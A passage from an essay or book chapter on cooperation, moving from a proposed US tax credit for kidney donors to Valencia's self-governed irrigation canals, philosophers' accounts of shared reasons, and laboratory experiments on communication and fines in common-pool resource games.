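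The donor must not know who will receive her kidney, so she cannot haggle with a patient as sellers do in Mashhad. Moeindarbari and Feizi also favour making the state the only buyer, so that patients get kidneys according to need. Ambagtsheer and colleagues agree that this could reduce exploitation, though it would do nothing about the poverty that leads people to sell.

The delay in payment makes the offer a little less tempting to desperate people. A man who faces eviction on Friday gains nothing from a credit he can claim only after the end of the tax year. But $10,000 is 40 per cent of a year's pay for someone who earns $25,000 and only 5 per cent for someone who earns $200,000, so the offer would still tempt poor people more. Some better-off people may accept it too. Hunner, who makes his living training programmers, gave his post the subtitle "buy one of my kidneys". He explains that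 a donation to a stranger usually starts a chain in which each patient's willing but incompatible relative gives a kidney to the next patient. Such a chain, he says, usually saves three or more lives.

The bill's sponsors state that the credit "shall not be treated as valuable consideration", the kind of payment the 1984 law forbids. This settles the legal question, but $50,000 is valuable, and a donor who would not have given without it has in effect sold her kidney. Brennan and Jaworski would see nothing wrong with that. Sandel might object, although the anonymity and the fixed sum make the arrangement look less like an ordinary sale.

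It is uncertain how many donors the credit would attract. Moeindarbari and Feizi cite one study in which a tax incentive in New York increased donations from living people unrelated to the patient, and another in which leave and tax laws in American states increased bone marrow donations but not organ donations. Those incentives were much smaller than $50,000.

Congress has not voted on the bill. On 1 September 2026 it was still in two House committees, with 17 Republican and 30 Democratic cosponsors, according to the American Nephrology Nurses Association's *119th Congress Legislative Tracking Chart* (2026). Its supporters had claimed 60 cosponsors in March, in Saving Lives of Kidney Failure Patients' *Update on the End Kidney Deaths Act* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

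A more modest bill, the Living Donor Protection Act, has got further. The Senate has passed it by unanimous consent, as the PKD Foundation (2026), a kidney disease charity, announced in December. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *Senate HELP Committee Passage of the Living Donor Protection Act*, the bill would stop insurers from discriminating against living donors and ensure that donors can take medical leave. It would not pay donors for their kidneys. The House must also pass the bill before it can become law.

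## Farmers who share an irrigation system

Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia share the River Turia under their own rules, and don't need prices or government officials to settle whose turn it is to take water. On 29 May 1435, 84 of them met at a monastery to write down the rules for two canals, the Benacher and the Faitanar. They decided who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, how to elect officials, and how much to fine people who broke the rules.

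The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom made these farmers well known among social scientists. Canal water is a common-pool resource, meaning that whatever one person takes is lost to the others and it is hard to keep anyone from taking it. By the mid-twentieth century, the farmers had been running their own canals for more than five hundred years. Yet Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, recalls that most scholars at the time thought markets were best for private goods and almost everything else needed a government to make selfish people contribute and limit what they took.

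### Taking turns

In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) explains that the right to water in Valencia belongs to the land, and that each irrigated plot has a share in proportion to its size. When water is abundant, which is rare, farmers take what they need whenever their canal has water.

Usually there isn't enough water for everyone at once, so the farmers take turns. The water goes to one side channel after another, and along each channel the farms receive it in a fixed order, from the head to the tail. When it reaches a farmer's gate, he may take as much as his crops need, for as long as he likes, provided he wastes none. If he isn't there to open the gate, he has to wait for the next round. Suppose ten farmers on a channel want water and only six have had it when the flow moves on to another channel. When the flow returns, it starts with the seventh, so those at the far end don't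 lose out every time.

In a severe drought, the crops that most need water get priority. At first, farmers are supposed to shorten their own turns by watering only those crops. If the drought continues, an elected officer called the syndic increasingly decides how long each farmer may keep his gate open.

The landowners on each canal meet every two or three years to elect the syndic, who must own and farm land there. They also elect a committee, drawn from the different parts of the canal, which decides when to close it for repairs. They can also change the rules at these meetings.

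On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. Farmers can bring complaints against each other or against a syndic. No syndic may judge a case from his own canal. Many people watch, no lawyers take part, and the court decides on the spot. Afterwards the syndics may discuss matters that affect all seven canals, such as when to start the rules for low water.

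### Stealing water

A farmer whose crops are wilting is strongly tempted to open his gate out of turn. But the next farmer in line is usually waiting in his own field for the water, so he can see who is taking it. Paid guards patrol the canals, the syndic supervises the guards, and the farmers can vote the syndic out.

In Castellón, which had a similar system, surviving books list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. About two-fifths were for attempts to get water illegally. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water. The 200 or so recorded thefts were less than 1 per cent of those 25,000 chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts for each one they caught, farmers would still have passed up about 97 per cent of their chances.

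The fines were tiny, a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much higher ones. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser a third, which gave them a reason to catch offenders but also to accuse people falsely. Low fines made false accusations less dangerous. They also meant that a normally honest farmer who stole water to save his crop was somewhat embarrassed but not ruined.

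Ostrom had hoped to find specific rules that successful systems around the world shared, but the rules varied too much, so she settled for broader features. Valencia has several of them: most people affected by the rules can help change them, monitors answer to the users, penalties start low, courts are cheap and nearby, and the government lets users make their own rules. Ostrom cites a review by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirmed that lasting systems have most of her features and failed ones do not. Her history of Valencia is open to dispute, and *LAS HUERTAS VALENCIANAS* (Peris-Albentosa 2015) calls for updating it.

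### Reasons that both farmers can accept

Suppose there is water for only one field today. One farmer's potatoes will die by Friday without it, while his neighbour's onions can wait a week. An official could order the onion grower to keep his gate shut. An auction would give the water to whoever paid more, which might well be the onion grower if he is richer. Water is sold this way in Alicante, further south, where farmers trade rights to it and the price can rise very high when the river is low.

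Under Valencia's drought rule, the potatoes get the water because they need it more. The onion grower can accept that reason as his own even if he doesn't care about potatoes, since he wants a canal on which nobody loses a crop needlessly, and next year the crop at risk may be his. He and his neighbour both want to get everyone's fields through the drought, and both helped choose how to do it. They are deciding together, at least when they accept the rule for that reason.

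They could also follow the rule as a truce. Each might think he ought to have all the water, and keep to his turn only because he isn't strong enough to take more. An observer would see the same gates opening at the same times. But if one of them became strong enough, he would have no reason to wait his turn.

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, argues that moral philosophers should start from a scene "in which we do something together", rather than, as they usually do, from one person doing something to or for another and the question of what result the first person ought to bring about. She credits the American philosopher John Rawls with seeing this, because in his thought experiment about justice a group of people must choose principles for their society and find reasons they can all share.

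Her argument is partly about ambitions. Thomas Nagel held that a man's desire to climb Kilimanjaro gives him a reason to climb it but gives nobody else a reason to help him. Korsgaard replies that the climber's desire isn't his only reason for thinking the climb worthwhile. He can tell us about the views or overcoming his fear, and we may come to see the point. On her account, people create values by taking an interest in things and by coming to share one another's ends, so values are neither private to one person nor already in the universe for us to find.

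Korsgaard thinks we should help people with their ends out of respect for them, without first having to decide that the ends are valuable. She agrees that we can't act on everyone's reasons, but says that someone nearby who needs help now does give us a reason to act. People who come to share an end more deeply also acquire special obligations to one another. Farmers on one canal are near each other and have a common end, whether or not they are friends.

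Korsgaard also denies that we can add up what is good for different people, because the total isn't good for anyone. A syndic who has to decide who goes without water in a drought can still compare what each farmer would lose, without adding the losses together. If one man would lose his whole crop and ten others would each lose a fifth of theirs, comparing them one by one favours the one man, although the ten would lose twice as much in total. That seems right to me when the ten can all get by, but it is harder to accept if there are a thousand of them.

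Her approach also changes how one looks at a famous example by Bernard Williams. A captain is about to shoot twenty captured villagers, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the twentieth. Philosophers mostly argue about whether Jim should shoot one villager to save the others. Korsgaard notes that some people think he must first find out, if he can, what the villagers want him to do. Asking them gives them some part in the decision, which they would not have if he only counted the lives he could save.

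### Reaching agreement and steering people

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas contrasted trying to reach an understanding with someone and trying to influence them to get what you want. In one of his examples, a professor asks a student in his seminar to fetch him a glass of water. She might question the facts (the nearest tap is too far away), his right to ask (he can't treat her as a servant), or his sincerity (he only wants to make her look small). If he is trying to reach an understanding with her, he has to be ready to answer all three objections, whereas a robber whose gun seems loaded can get what he wants without answering any.

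Habermas thought that money and power can coordinate people without anyone having to convince anyone else. This is often useful, since a supermarket could not sell much milk if it had to discuss each sale with the customer. But he objected to them taking over parts of life that depend on mutual understanding, such as bringing up children. He also thought that power needs more justification than money, because a person who has to take orders is at a disadvantage from the start, while neither side of an exchange is supposed to be. She therefore needs to be able to see the orders as legitimate.

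Valencia's syndic has the power to cut short a farmer's turn. But the farmer can ask him in public on Thursday whether the field next door was really drier, whether the rules allowed him to favour it, and whether he was just helping his cousin. If the syndic has no good answer, he may lose the case and perhaps the next election.

Many farmers at these meetings are no doubt mostly trying to get more water for themselves, but a selfish farmer can still have a good argument. What matters is whether he would drop his demand if the others showed that it was unfair, or just look for another way to get the water.

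Julius builds a political programme on acting for shared reasons. According to the publisher's description of *Reconstruction*, he uses the idea to explain why cooperation is valuable and why democratic law gives people reasons to obey it. He also wants public property to replace private property, and proposes that people can begin to act freely in an unfree society by setting out to rebuild it democratically. The book has apparently not been published. Its publisher gives its publication date as September 2022, but a Swiss bookseller lists it for December 2040.

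The Valencia case only partly supports this programme. Its farmers decide together about the canal but own their fields separately, so shared reasons do not seem to require all property to be public. Julius could answer that water and votes both go with the land, and that a man without land has to work for a landowner.

### What should we do?

Suppose a storm has damaged a canal in two places, and each repair takes two people. Two neighbours can each spend the morning at the upper break or the lower one, but they cannot talk to each other. If both choose the upper break, each gains 10. If both choose the lower one, each gains 1. If they go to different places, they gain nothing. Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game and its two choices High and Low.

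You should obviously both choose High, but this is surprisingly hard to show if each of you only tries to predict what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that your neighbour chooses High. You then gain 10*p* on average from High and 1 − *p* from Low, so High is better if *p* is more than 1/11. But your neighbour is making the same calculation about you, so to predict her choice you have to predict what she predicts about yours, and so on without end. If each of you expected the other to choose Low, you would both do best by choosing Low, because going to the upper break alone achieves nothing. You could therefore both spend the morning in the wrong place even though each of you did the best you could given what the other would do.

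Now suppose you ask what the two of you should do. The four combinations of choices give each of you 10, 1, 0 and 0. The best is for both to choose High, so your part is to choose High. You can work this out without first predicting what the other person will do. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden called this team reasoning.

Prediction won't always lead you and your neighbour to choose High, even when that is best for both of you. If you have no idea what she will do, you might give each of her choices a probability of one half. High is then worth 5 to you and Low only 0.5, so if she reasons in the same way, you both choose High. But this assumes that she chooses at random, and you know she doesn't. It also fails with different payoffs. Suppose that someone who chooses Low while the other chooses High gains 9.5. Both choosing High is still best for each of you, and neither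 could gain by switching. With the same probabilities, however, Low is now worth 5.25 and High still 5, so two people who reason in this way will both choose Low and get 1 each.

In the changed game, team reasoning is risky, because you get nothing if you choose High and your neighbour does not. You need some reason to think that she is also asking what the two of you should do. One conversation could give you that reason, even if neither of you could enforce an agreement.

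Sharing a canal is harder than Hi-Lo because a farmer can gain by cheating when the others do their part. If he asks what they should all do, he learns his share of the water, but he may still want more.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested whether people can keep such agreements without an outside authority. The title refers to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

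In the basic experiment, described in Ostrom (2005), eight people each repeatedly divided 10 or 25 tokens between a safe private investment and a common fund. A token in the private investment earned 5 cents. A fund holding *X* tokens produced 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, which the players shared in proportion to their contributions. Each extra token in the fund lowered the return on all the others, much as each farmer who takes water from a river leaves less for the rest.

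The group does best when *X* is 36, but at that point a player who raises his share from four tokens to five gains 7.75 cents, while the other seven lose a total of 8 cents. If everyone follows such incentives, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64. Players who start each round with 10 tokens then earn 66 cents a round each instead of about 91.

When groups did not talk, those with 10 tokens each earned 37 per cent of the most they could have gained from the fund. Those with 25 tokens each earned minus 3 per cent, so they would have been better off leaving the fund alone.

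When players could talk face to face before each round, the groups with 10 tokens reached nearly 100 per cent. The groups with 25 tokens reached 62 per cent, or 73 per cent in another table in the same book. Nobody could enforce a promise or see who had broken one. Even so, players with 10 tokens put in more than they had agreed only 5 per cent of the time, and those with 25 tokens did so 13 per cent of the time. When the total was too high, a complaint about an unknown "scumbucket" was often enough to bring it down.

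In another version the players could not talk, but they could pay a fee to fine one another. They did so often. The fines raised what they earned from the fund, but they spent so much on fees and fines that they ended up with substantially less. Some who had been fined apparently took revenge on players who had done nothing wrong.

Other groups could talk once and decide whether to have fines. Those that adopted their own system earned 90 per cent of the maximum after subtracting the fines. Fines therefore seem to work much better when people have agreed on what they are for. But groups that chose to have fines may have been better at cooperating anyway, so the choice itself may not explain all of the difference.

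Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis found much the same in a field experiment in Colombia, where people from ten villages played a similar game about cutting wood in a forest. In five villages the players could talk. In the other five, the experimenters announced the best limit for the group and fined anyone they caught exceeding it, but the chance of inspection was only 1 in 16. The villagers who could talk cut less wood in the game. This may be partly because people resent rules from outside, but the rule was also weakly enforced.

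Later experiments have mostly found that talk helps. Janssen, Lee and Tyson list several possible explanations: people may come to see themselves as a group, understand the game better, find out who is cooperative, make promises, or create norms. Only some of these have much to do with deciding together. If talk helped only because one player explained the arithmetic, good written instructions would work as well. The players' anger at broken promises suggests that talk did more than explain the game.

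The evidence on fines is less clear. *Peer punishment across payoff equivalent public good and common pool resource experiments* (Kingsley, 2015) found that letting people punish one another increased cooperation about equally in two kinds of game. But more cooperation does not always leave people richer, as the players found in 1992.

### Fines and unequal farmers

The farmers of Valencia decide together, but they still threaten each other with fines. Someone could say that they have replaced the state with a smaller one. A farmer who inherited his field never agreed to the rules of 1435, and like any citizen he can lose a vote.

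The fines are easier to justify than most threats. A farmer is not entitled to water out of turn, so threatening to fine him for taking it does not put him below a moral baseline. The fines also help him act on a reason he already has. He may be willing to wait his turn for the sake of a fair canal, but not if he suspects that everyone upstream is stealing. If he knows that guards will catch most thieves, he can be honest without losing out to them. The fine is still a threat to a neighbour who thinks the rules are nonsense and obeys only to avoid it, as the laps were to the coach's reluctant player.

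The Japanese village of Hirano found a sensible way to treat people who broke a rule because they disagreed with it. A guard patrolling common land found thirty people, including heads of leading families, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. Guards normally took fines in sake, but these offenders had to donate to the village school instead, which upheld the rule without treating them as ordinary thieves. Thirty people from poor families might not have been treated so leniently.

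Unequal power is a more serious problem for the ideal. To vote in Alicante's general assembly, a farmer must own at least 1.8 hectares of land, but 63 per cent of the farms there are smaller than one hectare. Most small farmers therefore have less say than German workers with a third of the seats on a company's board. Even a farmer who can vote may keep his objections to himself if he needs a rich neighbour to hire him at harvest, so a decision recorded as unanimous may not have had everyone's support.

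Habermas would say that this isn't agreement, because the poor man gave way to his neighbour's power and not to a better argument. That is right, but this standard makes genuine agreement hard to recognise. It would be a good sign if poorer farmers sometimes won an argument. It would also help if they could oppose richer farmers without risking their livelihoods, which is one of the attractions of an unconditional income.

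Experiments suggest that talking can help people cooperate even when their resources are unequal. Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and James Walker gave four players 24 tokens each and four others only 8. After talking, these groups did almost as well as groups with equal endowments. When the experimenters assigned the larger endowments at random, two-thirds of all contributions to the fund were exactly 8 tokens, which was everything a poorer player had and a third of what a richer one had. When players bought the larger endowments at auction, contributions varied more, perhaps because the buyers felt entitled to a bigger share.

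Position along a canal is another kind of inequality. In an experiment by Marco Janssen and colleagues, players first paid for a shared canal and then took water from it one after another, so those at the head could leave nothing for the rest. When players could talk freely, those at the head generally limited what they took, and those at the tail responded by paying their share. *Coordination and cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas* (Jarke-Neuert, 2023) reports a replication in another laboratory, with more statistical power, that found the same pattern even more strongly.

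This is encouraging, but the players at the tail had bargaining power because those at the head needed their money. On a real canal, the farmers at the head may need the others to help clear mud every spring. If they bought a machine to do that work, we would find out how much of their fairness had come from good reasons and how much from needing help.

### People who are not at the meeting

Valencia's landowners elect the syndic. Hired labourers who work in the same fields cannot vote, and neither can people with dry land who would like some of the water. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a free discussion, and a meeting of landowners hardly meets that standard.

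The farmers can reply that they have to limit who joins, because the canal would soon run dry if anyone could. Ostrom counts clear boundaries among the features of lasting systems. But a boundary can be useful to the people inside it and still be unfair to those outside. The landowners have imposed a duty on others without asking them, just as the farmer in Kant's valley does by fencing a field. They can't fix this just by deciding well among themselves. The labourer would need a say in some wider body that makes the law of land and water.

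Including people in the discussion also has a practical benefit. Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker repeated the experiment with 25 tokens but let only six of the eight players talk. When the two outsiders could put in as much as they liked, the group's gains rose only from minus 12 per cent to 6 per cent of the maximum. When the researchers limited how much the outsiders could put in, the gains reached 80 per cent. Unrestricted outsiders did damage directly, and an insider who broke the agreement could also hope that the others would blame an outsider.

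Some groups are too large for everyone to speak. The 84 irrigators of 1435 could meet in a monastery, but if 50 million citizens each spoke for one minute, the meeting would last 95 years. Requiring everyone to agree causes problems even in a village. Ostrom reports that Swiss villages that need unanimity to change the rules for their common land have adapted to rising labour costs more slowly than the others.

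Because there are many farmers in Valencia, they divide the work. Neighbours along a channel arrange their turns, the landowners on each canal elect a syndic, and the syndics settle matters that affect all the canals. A similar division can work in cities. When Ostrom and her colleagues compared American police forces in the 1970s, they found no case in which a large central department did better than small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But metropolitan areas did better when only a few organisations ran services such as radio communications and crime laboratories.

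In a country, most people will still live under laws they did not help write. Habermas answers that public debate can influence elected lawmakers, who then have to defend their decisions with reasons that citizens can question. This is worth having, though it is much less direct than a farmer talking to the neighbor at the next irrigation gate. A citizen who loses the argument has to obey anyway, and often will never meet anyone on the other side.

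Farmers can start large projects themselves. Alicante's farmers took the initiative in building the Tibi Dam in 1594, which doubled their usable water. Landowners who paid for it received rights to the new supply. In Valencia, a dam opened in 1951 under the dictator Francisco Franco and was called the Generalísimo after him. It has done much to even out the river's flow, so the farmers now need their drought rules less often.
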